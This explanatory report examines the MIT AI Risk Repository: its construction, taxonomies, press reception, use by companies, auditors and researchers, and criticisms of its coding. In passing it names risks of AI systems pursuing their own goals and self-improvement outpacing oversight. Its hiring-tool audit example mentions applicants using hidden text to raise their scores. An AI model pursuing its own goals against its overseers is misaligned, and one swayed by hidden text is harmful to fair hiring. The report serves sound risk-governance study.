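# Reception, uses and criticisms of the MIT AI Risk Repository

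## What the repository is and how the press received it in 2024

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a free online database of risks from artificial intelligence. The researchers who built it copied risks from lists that other people had already published into a spreadsheet, then sorted them with two classification systems, or taxonomies. They did not try to discover new risks or measure known ones. The first version came out in August 2024 with a long paper and a website, and the name refers to the database, paper and website together.

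Peter Slattery led the work at MIT FutureTech, a research group that Neil Thompson heads at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their eight co-authors included people from the University of Queensland, KU Leuven in Belgium, the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology) and Harmony Intelligence (a company that tests AI systems for safety).

Slattery told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that the group built the database because it wanted to find out how organizations were responding to AI risks and needed a full list to check them against. Slattery compared the lists already published to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, useful but incomplete. They also used terms inconsistently with one another. *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), the paper that accompanied the launch, explains that two lists can use the heading "privacy" for different harms.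 Of the 43 lists the team used, only three defined "risk", and each did so differently. One defined it as "the impact of uncertainty on objectives", another as the combination of an event's consequence and its likelihood, and the third as hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability.

### What a row contains

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a large index of academic research, and seven preprint servers. The search and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 records. The team screened 7,945 of them and skipped the rest, which screening software that learns from its users' choices had ranked as less likely to be relevant. They read 91 texts in full and kept 43 as source documents, most of them journal articles and preprints.

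Each row of the database, called an entry, holds one category or subcategory of risk from one source document. It gives the document's title, authors and year, the name and description of the risk in the original wording, and a page number so that users can check the source. It also places the risk in the two taxonomies. For example, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published a list of language-model risks in 2022, and its subcategory "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" is one entry. If another document has a general heading for privacy risks, that heading is also an entry.

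So the 777 entries at launch described fewer than 777 separate dangers. When sorting them, the team discarded 43 that did not fit its definition of a risk and found another 65 too vague to classify by cause.

### The two taxonomies

The team built each of the two taxonomies by trying to sort the entries into an existing scheme and changing the scheme wherever entries did not fit.

The Domain Taxonomy sorts entries by the kind of hazard or harm. It is based on the same 2022 list by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas. Many entries did not fit any of these, especially those about AI systems that fail or pursue their own goals, so the team added a seventh domain, which turned out to be the largest. The domains were divided into 23 subdomains at launch. The Weidinger entry about leaks belongs in subdomain 2.1, on the compromise of privacy. Some entries could go in several places (disinformation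 written by AI is both misinformation and misuse), and the team put each of these only where it seemed most relevant.

The launch version divided up as follows. The last column gives the share of source documents with at least something on the domain.

| Domain | Example of a subdomain | Share of entries | Share of source documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unequal performance across groups | 16% | 71% |
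| 2. Privacy and security | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 14% | 68% |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information | 7% | 44% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 14% | 68% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use | 8% | 41% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Competitive dynamics | 18% | 73% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | Lack of capability or robustness | 24% | 76% |

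The Causal Taxonomy sorts the same entries by how the risk comes about. It derives from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and has three categories. Entity is whether a human or an AI system causes the risk. Intent is whether the outcome is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. Timing is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, when end users, not just developers, are using the product. Each category also has an "Other" option for entries that are unclear or fit both descriptions.

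The coders often used "Other" because they followed each document's wording and tried not to guess what its authors meant. According to one entry, for example, the tools that programmers use to build large language models are complex and "could bring threats to the developed LLM". Either a human or an AI system might exploit that weakness, and the wording doesn't specify which, so the team coded the Entity as Other.

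At launch, the two most common combinations were an AI system causing harm unintentionally after deployment (accidents, 18% of entries) and a human causing harm intentionally after deployment (misuse, 17%). Users can also filter by both taxonomies at once, for instance to separate entries about a developer training a model on toxic text from entries about a finished model showing toxic text to its users.

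### Growth since the launch

The number of entries in the database has more than doubled since August 2024, so any figure for its size needs a date. The database then held 777 entries from 43 source documents. According to the version history in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the team added 13 documents in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025, for a total of 74. The number of entries passed 1,600 with the April 2025 version and was 1,725 in the journal version of the paper, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) published in *Patterns* in March.

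The project's own pages give inconsistent counts of the repository's entries and source documents. The December 2025 announcement says "over 1,700" entries near the top and "over 1,600", from 65 documents, further down. Its rounded figures for the successive versions add up to about 1,870, which is too high. In June 2026, the home page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the wider programme that now includes the repository, still listed the new count of entries alongside the old count of documents.

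The categories have also changed slightly. By December 2025 there was a 24th subdomain, for risks that arise when several AI systems interact. In the 2024 paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the project page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* had these numbers swapped as of June 2026. Anyone who joins data from different years by subdomain number will therefore confuse fraud with cyberattacks and weapons.

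### The launch in the press

MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, announced the repository in a press release headlined "Global AI adoption is outpacing risk understanding". The laboratory opened with the growth of AI use in American industry, from 3.7% to 5.45% in about five months, then said that even the most thorough existing list of AI risks overlooks about 30% of them.

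That claim is less precise than the paper behind it. The most comprehensive source document touched on 16 of the 23 subdomains, so it missed 30% of the subdomains, which is not the same as missing 30% of the risks. The shortfall is not very surprising, because the team built the subdomains by pooling the contents of all 43 documents, and the combined list will nearly always be wider than any one of them. Ten of the documents were about large language models only, and the average document covered 34% of the subdomains. This is good evidence that a reader who consults a single list will miss things, but it doesn't show that the lists were badly made.

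Several outlets repeated the announcement and added little. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* led with the gaps, and the journalist, Nicole Kobie, described the lists as "adoption frameworks" meant to promote safe use. Most were research papers, and 26 of the 43 had a corresponding author at a university. The headline is also inaccurate, since the database does not rank risks. BigDATAwire's *MIT Releases a Comprehensive Repository of AI Risks* (2024) led with the lack of any single place to look risks up. VentureBeat led with how the database helps organizations, giving the example of a company that builds a hiring tool and looks up the entries on discrimination. TechCrunch and Forbes also ran articles. MIT News summarized both, quoting Slattery from each, but gave different numbers of risks: "over 750" in the notice about Forbes and "over 70", presumably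 a slip for 700, in the one about TechCrunch.

Other figures also changed in public coverage. Slattery and colleagues found that 68% of the source documents covered privacy and security and 44% covered misinformation. A week after the launch, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024), an interview with Slattery, gave these figures as "more than 70%" and "around 40%", which widened the gap from 24 percentage points to about 30. VentureBeat reported more than 700 "unique" risks, and MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks* reported 777 "different" ones, although the team had counted headings in documents rather than distinct risks. BigDATAwire said the researchers had screened over 17,000 documents, more than twice the actual number.

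The worst misreading concerned the Timing code, which records when a risk occurs, not when anybody notices it. In 65% of entries the risk arises after deployment, and in 10% before it. Boing Boing's *MIT's AI risk database exposes 700 ways AI could ruin your life* (2024), which credits an article by Scott J. Mulligan in *MIT Technology Review*, misreported this as only 10% of risks being "spotted before deployment". Kobie drew the same conclusion in ITPro, writing that "we didn't know this would happen until it did". Similar wording appears even in the interview with Slattery, where risks "were found" after deployment. But a researcher who predicts in 2021 that criminals will use chatbots for fraud has spotted, well in advance, a risk that arises after deployment. The 65% figure is therefore not evidence that developers keep being taken by surprise.

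Boing Boing's list of the most common risks has the smaller fault of mixing one whole domain, system safety (76%), with two subdomains, discrimination (63%) and privacy (61%). The list omits socioeconomic and environmental harms, the second most common domain at 73%.

The coverage quoted hardly anyone from outside the project. VentureBeat quoted Slattery and Thompson, BigDATAwire quoted only Thompson, and ITPro also quoted Soroush Pour, a co-author and the head of Harmony Intelligence. The press release quoted one outsider, Taniel Yusef of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, who said that studies of AI risk in niches such as military decision-making are hard to find, and that the repository helps researchers discuss the technical side of AI risk with experts from non-technical fields. None of the three outlets used the quotation. Yusef was not entirely independent of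 the project, since by June 2026 the project page listed Yusef among those who had given feedback, though without giving the date of the feedback.

### Would anyone use it?

The press raised few doubts about the database itself. The limitations that BigDATAwire and ITPro reported were ones the team had disclosed. The search could have missed documents, published lists are slow to include new or specialized dangers, and the researchers' own bias might have affected the result. BigDATAwire also pointed out that the database did not cover how likely a risk is or how one risk affects another.

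Boing Boing was blunter, and asked whether any Silicon Valley startup would actually consult the list before it rushed out another generative AI feature. The jibe came without evidence, but the question was fair, because making a list free does not by itself change what companies do. Slattery reported over 35,000 users of the website in less than a week, which shows curiosity but little more, and expected that the material "will need some modification before it is useful for most audiences". When the interviewer asked whether naming a risk in this way can reduce it, Slattery gave the example of security vulnerabilities, which a company can look for with penetration tests, meaning attacks that it stages on its own systems. The example is convenient, because security teams ran such tests long before the repository existed, and there is no comparable routine for a subdomain like the loss of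 human autonomy.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, another co-author, argued in the press release that the institutions now working on AI governance need a more complete understanding of the risks. He may be right, but governments that accept the same list of risks might still disagree about what to do, because they may disagree about which risks are likely or urgent. The launch version had no information about likelihood or urgency.

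The team answered both worries by saying that the list is only a start. "We are starting with a comprehensive checklist," Thompson said in the release, and the team planned to use it to find shortcomings in how organizations respond to the risks. Experts would first rate the risks. The researchers would then check public documents from leading AI developers and other large companies to see whether they respond to the risks, and whether their response is in proportion to the experts' concern. Slattery had originally wanted to do this study. The ratings took nearly two years and came out in June 2026 in Noetel's *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts.

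## How companies, auditors and governments use it

At least two companies had built the unranked list into their own tools before the experts' ratings came out in June 2026. The project's figures for its reach are large but hard to connect with uses of this kind. In November 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page listed over 370,000 website users, 800,000 views and 360 citations. It also listed more than 50 presentations and other engagements, including talks at NIST (the US standards agency) and the SEC (the US securities regulator).

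Like the visitor count from the launch week, these numbers measure attention. They also cover the whole initiative, which runs a tracker of AI incidents and several other databases besides the repository. The same page has six testimonials, chosen by the project, and most are general praise. For instance, a vice president at Leidos, an American defence contractor, called the repository "a key anchor in my AI Governance work" without describing the work. Only one testimonial describes a particular product built with the repository's help, and it comes from the company Credo AI.

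### Credo AI's controls

Credo AI sells software that helps companies manage their AI systems and comply with the rules on them. Its Harmonized Controls Framework links lists of regulations, risks and controls. A control is something a company does to reduce a risk, such as testing a model for bias before release. *AI Governance Intelligence, Unified and Free* (Eisenberg and Sanders, 2026) explains that a user can start from a regulation, follow links to the risks it addresses, and go from each risk to the controls that reduce it. The company put the framework online for free in March 2026, and its *AI Governance Insights Hub* now has 80 risks and 116 controls.

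Ian Eisenberg, Credo AI's head of AI, wrote in the testimonial that the repository gave the company "a structured starting point for our own risk taxonomy". He also credited a separate MIT list with helping the company organize its controls. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) compiled that list from 13 documents. The list sorts 831 mitigations (actions that make a risk less likely or less harmful) into four groups: governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability.

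Credo AI's own pages only partly confirm this. In the March announcement, Eisenberg and Sanders call public sources such as the repository "valuable raw material" and stress what the company added, but they don't credit any of these sources as a basis. The company's grouping of its controls is better evidence. Four of its five groups match the MIT team's almost word for word: governance, technical security, operational processes and transparency. The fifth is human-AI interaction.

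The borrowing is easier to trace in an older Credo AI scheme, *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025), though it is unclear whether the new framework grew out of it. The older scheme lists 50 risk scenarios and 42 controls, and gives sources for most of the scenarios. It credits the MIT repository for 29 scenarios, IBM's AI Risk Atlas for 19 and NIST's risk framework for 14, often naming more than one source. It cites only the repository for 12 scenarios, including the loss of human agency and the centralization of power. The number drawn from the repository is probably a little higher than 29, because two uncredited scenarios, "False or misleading information" and "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", have exactly the same names as subdomains in the repository.

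Turning one of these categories into something a client can check takes several steps. Subdomain 1.3 of the repository, for example, covers unequal performance across groups. Eisenberg and colleagues briefly describe a scenario, "Disparate model performance", in which an AI system is less accurate for some groups than for others. The matching control, number 14, calls for a test dataset, a measure of fairness and a comparison of results between demographic groups.

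The client then turns the control into tasks for its own system. For example, an employer in New York City would add a calculation of disparate impact, meaning a difference in outcomes between groups, because the city's Local Law 144 requires one for automated hiring tools. Finally, the client keeps evidence that it has done each task. For the control on who may access an AI system, the evidence includes configuration files and audit logs. This is an improvement on a heading in a spreadsheet because an outsider can ask to see the logs.

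Eisenberg and colleagues also found that their sources left out some risks that matter to companies. None had a category for operational problems, such as fitting an AI system into existing software, so the team wrote one. Academic lists often omitted dependence on suppliers, so the team drew on NIST to cover it. A company that used only the repository could therefore overlook some ordinary business risks.

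They acknowledge that they did not measure how much any control reduces a risk and that they tested the scheme mostly by interviewing colleagues. They also warn that using it does not guarantee that a company meets its obligations. Credo AI's case is good evidence that the repository saves work for people drawing up a list of risks, but the company has published no measurements in these documents of whether any client's AI system became safer as a result.

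### IBM and two nonprofits

The project's page also mentions an organization, probably IBM, that uses the repository in "open-source risk tooling". *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool with nine lists of AI risks, including the repository. The user describes a planned system in ordinary language (the paper's example is a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms) and chooses one of the lists. A language model suggests which risks apply, and the user reviews the suggestions. For each risk, the tool shows similar risks from the other lists, along with controls and tests.

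IBM's documentation page *Concepts* confirms that the tool includes the repository. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report over 5,700 visits to the tool's online demonstration and some positive informal feedback, but they don't report how often users chose the MIT list.

IBM's tool also contains Credo AI's Unified Control Framework, which had borrowed from both MIT and IBM. The MIT team's 831 mitigations include the 42 controls from that framework, and Credo AI then used the MIT list to help organize its newer controls. This borrowing is legitimate, and the borrowers mostly name their sources. But finding the same risk under the names of MIT, IBM and Credo AI is not evidence of three independent opinions.

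The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, sorts incidents using the repository's categories and includes the repository in its *List of taxonomies*. However, the two projects have close ties. Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech leads the incident classification, and Sean McGregor, who launched the database, advises the MIT initiative.

The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups. Madhu Srikumar, its head of AI safety governance, wrote in a testimonial that the repository gives policy debates a firmer basis and makes them more empirical by "enabling us to map real-world incidents" to its categories. "Us" could mean the Partnership or the policy community in general, and Srikumar doesn't name any publication that resulted from this mapping. The testimonial shows that a senior employee values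 the repository, but it is weaker evidence of use than IBM's software, which anybody can download and inspect.

### Governments

The MIT initiative's most prominent citations are in two assessments of AI safety that the British government published, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A citation can mean that the writers adopted the repository's categories, borrowed a definition or just listed the paper as further reading. The project doesn't specify which applies here, so the citations alone are not evidence that any government classifies risks using the repository's categories.

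The two reports are not wholly independent endorsements either. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the repository, also co-wrote both reports, and their first author, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supplied one of the six testimonials. Some borrowing in the opposite direction is easy to document, since Saeri and colleagues took their definition of AI and 26 of their mitigations from the 2025 report.

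The talk at NIST is also weak evidence of adoption. The agency's website hosts Thompson's slides, *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*. One slide sets out how the MIT initiative can help NIST, and another suggests gaps that NIST might help to close, such as the lack of an agreed definition of an AI incident. Thompson was offering cooperation, and hosting the slides doesn't show whether NIST accepted.

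Thompson's slides show the project using its own categories in a study of companies that the team had planned since the launch. The researchers found 13,000 public documents on AI and narrowed them down to between one and 16 per company. They then matched each company's statements, such as a warning that criminals can use AI to scale up phishing, with the 24 subdomains. Thompson described the results as preliminary and listed what organizations do privately among the open questions. That question is important because a company may mention a risk in its annual report after years of work on it or without having done any.

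The project has also worked with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to sort more than 1,000 laws, policies and similar documents by risk and other categories, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). This research could help officials find gaps in the law, but it doesn't show that officials use it.

More ambitiously, Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators use the Causal Taxonomy to choose remedies, with training requirements for risks caused by human decisions and technical standards for risks caused by AI systems. The second pairing is doubtful. If a recruitment model favours men, someone classifying the risk may well record the AI system as the cause, but an employer chose the model and can stop using it, so a rule for employers might work better than a technical standard. Slattery and colleagues concede in the same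 paper that many "AI risks" require people to step in during design, development or governance.

### Auditors, and an example

Slattery and colleagues propose that auditors and compliance officers use the Domain Taxonomy, structuring audits around its seven domains and drawing on the repository's entries for things to test. A company can use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when it reviews a design, then show due diligence by recording how it deals with each relevant one.

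The repository's creators describe it as a foundation for developing objective audit standards, so someone still has to write the standards. The repository has no criteria for deciding when a particular system poses a risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also instructs AI assistants that read its website not to present its data as legal or safety advice.

The proposal comes without a worked case, but it is easy to try on an ordinary system. Suppose an employer buys a tool that reads job applications, scores them and passes the best to a recruiter. The auditor can quickly set aside subdomains like weapons development and AI welfare, with a note of the reason. About ten of the 24 clearly apply, including these seven:

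| Subdomain | Question it prompts | What the auditor must supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination | Does the tool reject more women or older applicants? | The groups to compare and the gap that counts as unfair |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | Does it misjudge people with foreign qualifications more often? | A separate judgement of who was qualified |
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | Can it infer a pregnancy or an illness from a CV? | The data protection law that applies |
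| 2.2 Security vulnerabilities | Can applicants raise their score with hidden text? | An attack to try |
| 5.1 Overreliance | Does the recruiter still read applications with low scores? | Records of what the recruiter opens |
| 7.3 Lack of robustness | Does the score change if the same CV arrives in another file format? | Pairs of test CVs and an acceptable margin |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency | Can the employer tell rejected applicants why? | The standard that an explanation has to meet |

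The checklist is useful here mainly because it is broad. An auditor hired to look for bias would have thought of the first two rows without it, but might well have skipped hidden text or the recruiter's habits. Radical Compliance's *Repository of AI Risks Available*, a commentary for compliance officers, suggests that audit teams share such work with other departments, for example by taking security questions to the head of information security.

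Most of the auditor's work is in the last column. Suppose the tool passes 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, so the women's pass rate is 70% of the men's. Under the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough test for hiring procedures, a ratio below 80% is a warning sign. But with so few applicants, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in seven even if the tool treated men and women alike. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same pass rates, it would almost never appear by chance. The auditor has to know the rule, decide whether it is the right one and collect enough data, and subdomain 1.1 doesn't help with any of this.

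The auditor will also have to look elsewhere for detailed research. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that dealt with a single sector or a single category of risk, such as types of unfair decision-making. That was reasonable for a general list, but it left out much of the literature most relevant to a hiring tool. They advise people who work in a narrow field to consider more specialized taxonomies.

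One weakness of keeping a record for every subdomain is that a company can fill it in without doing much. For "overreliance", the employer might write that all recruiters receive training, but the auditor would still need to find out whether recruiters ever open applications that the tool has ranked near the bottom.

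## How researchers have used the categories, and how reliable they are

An auditor who uses the subdomains as a checklist mainly needs the list to be broad. Researchers often count how many entries or incidents fall into each category and compare the totals. They also need the coding to be reliable, because different coders might have produced different totals.

### How the team coded the entries

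Five of the repository's authors copied entries from the source documents, each working alone, and three authors coded them. A single person coded each entry, following the source's wording, and could bring doubtful cases to the team. By the 2026 version of their paper, Slattery and colleagues had assigned a domain to 1,506 of the 1,725 entries. The others were too vague or did not describe a risk. One source, for example, had a category called "Governance - Regulation" but never explained how regulation was a risk.

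The team checked its choice of documents more thoroughly than its coding. In a trial, two people independently screened the same 23 articles and agreed on 21. No second person repeated the coding, so it has no agreement rate.

Agreement on where an entry belongs matters because each entry has only one place, although Slattery and colleagues say the domains are not mutually exclusive. For example, disinformation written by AI could go in any of three subdomains. Subdomain 3.1 covers AI systems that inadvertently spread falsehoods, 3.2 covers personalized misinformation that erodes a shared sense of reality, and 4.1 covers people who use AI to run disinformation campaigns.

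If a government uses a chatbot to write fake news, 4.1 is the obvious choice. But if an entry mentions only that cheap AI text could flood the internet with falsehoods before an election, without identifying a culprit, a coder could defend any of the three categories. The entry will then appear only under the one the coder picks. A reader who opens only the Misinformation domain will therefore miss much of the material on disinformation, and that domain's small share of the entries (7% at launch) understates how much the source documents cover false information.

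### What developers and researchers overlook

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) uses the categories to compare what developers worry about, what researchers worry about and what has gone wrong. It starts with Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Each model can have a "model card", a page on which its developer describes the model and, ideally, its risks.

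They collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, and most of those sections were unfilled templates. That left 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, with substantive risk sections. These contained 37,401 mentions of risks, which the team reduced to 2,863 distinct risks by merging duplicates.

Rao and colleagues then compared the full set of mentions with 967 entries from an earlier version of the repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They used GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, to sort the mentions and incidents into the repository's seven domains. It classified each one three times, and the team kept an answer only if it came up at least twice. For the repository's entries, they used the existing human coding.

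| Domain | Mentions in model cards | Repository entries | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| 3. Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers mostly wrote about the two remaining domains. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of their mentions and 27% of incidents, while system safety, failures and limitations made up 37% of mentions and 24% of incidents. Developers wrote little about privacy or effects on society. Researchers wrote far more about effects on society, and Rao and colleagues defend this focus because slow harms such as growing inequality seldom make the news and so seldom enter an incident database.

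Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use and misinformation. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of the incidents. In one, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. The closest warning in the model cards, that a video model "outputs realistic faces", doesn't specify what harm to guard against.

The conclusion about developers is convincing, because a gap between 4% and 22% is too wide for a few debatable codings to explain. The 4% is rough, though, since a warning that developers copied from one card to a thousand others counts a thousand times. The conclusion about researchers is weaker. "Overlook" is a strong word for a topic like misinformation, which 44% of the source documents covered at launch. The gap on malicious use is also only five percentage points, and some of it could arise because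 people coded the repository while a language model coded the incidents.

### A language model repeats the coding

To check their method, Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the repository's entries into the seven domains and compared its answers with the human coding, which also helps to judge how much the change of coder matters. The two matched 83% of the time. Guessing in proportion to the domains' sizes would produce a match about one time in six, so the definitions are evidently clear enough for a newcomer to apply to most entries. The model also scored 81% on macro F1, a measure that gives small domains the same weight as large ones, so the good result did not come from the large domains alone.

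The team reviewed the mismatches and decided that many were not necessarily errors. One entry covered the risk that AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The human coder had classified it as discrimination and the model classified it as misinformation, but either category is reasonable, as is privacy.

Another of their examples is less persuasive. It is a sentence about how anonymous people can build up wealth online, as the unknown inventor of Bitcoin did. The human coder had classified it as AI system safety, and the model classified it as malicious use. Rao and colleagues thought the word "anonymous" justified the model's choice. But the sentence probably belongs to an argument that an AI system could gather money in the same way, in which case the human coder's choice was right.

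There are enough mismatches to affect the comparison with incidents. The model put 32 entries under malicious use and 26 under misinformation that the human coders had put elsewhere. The human coders had fewer than 60 entries under misinformation in total. Rao and colleagues don't report how many entries the model moved out of these two domains. If it moved none, its labels would increase misinformation's share of the repository by almost half and raise malicious use's share from 17% to about 20%, closer to the 22% among incidents.

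Combining the two domains avoids the problem of disinformation, since it no longer matters which of them an entry is in. Together they make up 23% of the repository's entries and 35% of incidents. Even if all the model's extra entries were counted, the repository's share would reach only 29%. Researchers' lists probably give these dangers less space than the news does, but the size of the difference is unknown.

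The 83% is how often a language model chose the same domain as whichever author had coded the entry, whose answer Rao and colleagues treated as correct. It is not a measure of inter-rater reliability, which is how often people who code the same entries independently choose the same category. Two people might agree more often, because they would understand the context better, or they might agree less often. The test also covered only the seven domains. Agreement on the 24 subdomains is probably much lower, and it can't be higher, because two coders who choose the same subdomain have also chosen the same domain.

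### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Researchers have also used the subdomains to assess a company's safety policy. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and the safeguards that should follow. Alexander Saeri also co-authored the repository, so this was not an independent use of it.

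Coggins and colleagues identified the risks that OpenAI prioritised for evaluation and matched them with the 24 subdomains. They then used a scheme from design theory to grade how strongly the document calls for each evaluation, with grades that include allowing, requesting and demanding it.

OpenAI had three priorities: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Coggins and colleagues matched these with three of the repository's 24 subdomains and concluded that OpenAI's framework gives low priority to evaluating the other 21. The framework doesn't require evaluation of any risk, including the three priorities. It requests some research on three of the 21, including AI systems that pursue their own goals, and only allows evaluation of the remaining 18. Coverage is incomplete even within the subdomain on cyberattacks and weapons, because the framework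 doesn't request any evaluation of whether a model could help to develop autonomous weapons or powerful explosives.

OpenAI's three priorities correspond to three subdomains only by coincidence. Two of them, cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, belong in subdomain 4.2. Coggins and colleagues placed the third, self-improvement, under both dangerous capabilities (7.2) and governance failure (6.5). They included governance because OpenAI fears that rapid self-improvement would outpace its oversight. That choice is debatable, since testing whether a model can do AI research doesn't test whether anyone can govern it.

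Without governance failure, the count would be two subdomains out of 24. If the repository had a separate subdomain for cyberattacks, the count would be four out of 25. It could even be one out of 24, because all three priorities would fit in subdomain 7.2, whose definition mentions weapons development and cyber-offence as well as AI development.

On any of these counts the framework leaves out most of the subdomains, so the finding that it is narrow still holds. The exact figure of 21 means little, partly because it gives every subdomain equal weight although the framework deals only with severe harm. Some subdomains, such as environmental harm, are also not abilities that a company could test for in a model. Coggins and colleagues point out that OpenAI tested two of its models for bias, hallucinations and other problems outside the framework. Their most serious criticism, that OpenAI's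 chief executive can reject the recommendations of the company's safety advisers, is based on the framework's text, not on the repository.

### A tool that avoids the overlap

Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *LITMUS*, describe a tool from IBM Research that uses the subdomains to assess the risks of a planned AI system. The tool combines a description of the system with one subdomain to form a claim, for instance that unfair discrimination is a risk in voice control for cars. It then searches the web for evidence and checks whether the evidence supports the claim. Overlap between subdomains does little damage here because each subdomain gets its own yes or no, so a system that could spread disinformation can receive a yes under both Misinformation and Malicious actors.

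LITMUS scored 0.91 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and missed risks, in a test of 200 cases drawn from real incidents and 120 invented cases in which the risk should not apply. An ordinary language model scored 0.92 on the same test but did worse when the wording denied the risk, answering 83% correctly compared with 89% for LITMUS.

Three experts also reviewed a sample of 50 of LITMUS's judgments and agreed with one another 72% of the time on average. This figure measures agreement about the tool's output, not about the repository's coding. The tool performs poorly on thinly documented subdomains such as multi-agent risks, where it finds little evidence and tends to answer no. Tirupathi and colleagues note that another list of risks could replace MIT's, so their results don't show that MIT's categories are better than others.

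### What the authors concede and what others criticize

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that extracting and coding the data in duplicate would have reduced the risk of bias or error. They have not tested whether outsiders can sort new risks reliably, and they call for a study of inter-rater reliability with coders from outside the team.

They also concede that choosing between humans and AI as the cause of a risk is a simplification, because many risks arise from both. If a hiring tool misjudges an applicant and a recruiter accepts the score without checking it, neither has caused the harm alone. The repository puts such cases under "Other", along with entries whose cause is unclear. In the 2026 version, 42% of entries name AI as the cause, 38% name humans and 21% are "Other". With so many entries under "Other", the four-point lead for AI doesn't establish that the source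 documents attribute risks to AI systems more often than to people.

Soon after the launch, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposed a third option for the cause, "combination of humans and AI". This would separate joint causes from unclear ones, but perhaps for fewer entries than one might hope. This is because the coders follow the source's wording and, according to Slattery and colleagues, existing lists rarely explain how people and AI interact to produce a risk.

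The same paper criticises the two taxonomies for not cleanly separating causes from effects, since domain 7, on system safety, failures and limitations, also contains causes. The criticism is right, and this overlap makes the largest domain hard to compare with the others. Suppose a program that detects skin cancer often misses tumours on dark skin. The harm is unequal performance across groups (1.3) and the cause is a lack of robustness (7.3), so a researcher classifying the event has to choose between two categories that both fit.

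In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) discuss the overlap as it affects incidents, which the MIT team also sorts into these categories. They accept that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. They see no fault in having several taxonomies, because each can answer a different question, and they leave open whether categories could be made mutually exclusive without becoming too coarse to be informative. They also describe the Domain Taxonomy as a classification of harms, although the 2024 critics say it isn't one.

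In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) praise the repository's breadth but say its theoretical focus on model developers neglects what smaller companies need to reduce risks. That is a little unfair to a database of risks, since the MIT team lists remedies separately. In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) regret that the taxonomy comes as spreadsheets rather than in a formal vocabulary that software can interpret.

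The critics give good reasons to expect coders to disagree, but none of them recoded a sample of entries to measure how often this happens. Two outsiders could measure it by coding the same 200 randomly chosen entries using only the published definitions. If they agreed on 80% of them, the agreement rate across all entries would probably be within about six points of that.

### Which uses hold up

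The categories are fairly safe to use for finding material, because each entry keeps its original wording and a page reference. Readers can judge the text directly even if a coder has put it in an unexpected category. Someone looking for work on election disinformation, for example, may need to search both Misinformation and Malicious actors.

The repository is also good enough for checking whether a list or policy has missed a broad topic. A document with ten entries on system safety still covers the topic if a second coder moves two of them to other categories. Rare topics need more care. AI welfare appears in only two of the source documents (3%), so a single disputed entry could change that figure by half.

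The exact percentages by category are not reliable enough to support an argument. Besides the doubts about coding, they depend on how finely each source document divides its subject, since a document with ten subheadings on privacy adds ten entries instead of one. Readers can safely say that the launch version had far more entries on system safety (24%) than on misinformation (7%), but not that discrimination (16%) received more attention than malicious use (14%).

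## What the catalogue leaves out: a ranking, catastrophic risk and non-English sources

The percentages in the database also depend on which documents the team included. Slattery and colleagues searched only for English-language texts because they lacked the resources to find and translate others. They also excluded lists that covered only one place.

Both rules disadvantage some regions. The language rule would exclude a Portuguese list of AI risks in Brazil, and the single-country rule would exclude even an English translation. The single-country rule also applies to the United States, but it probably has less effect there because American authors also write many of the general lists.

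### Where the source documents come from

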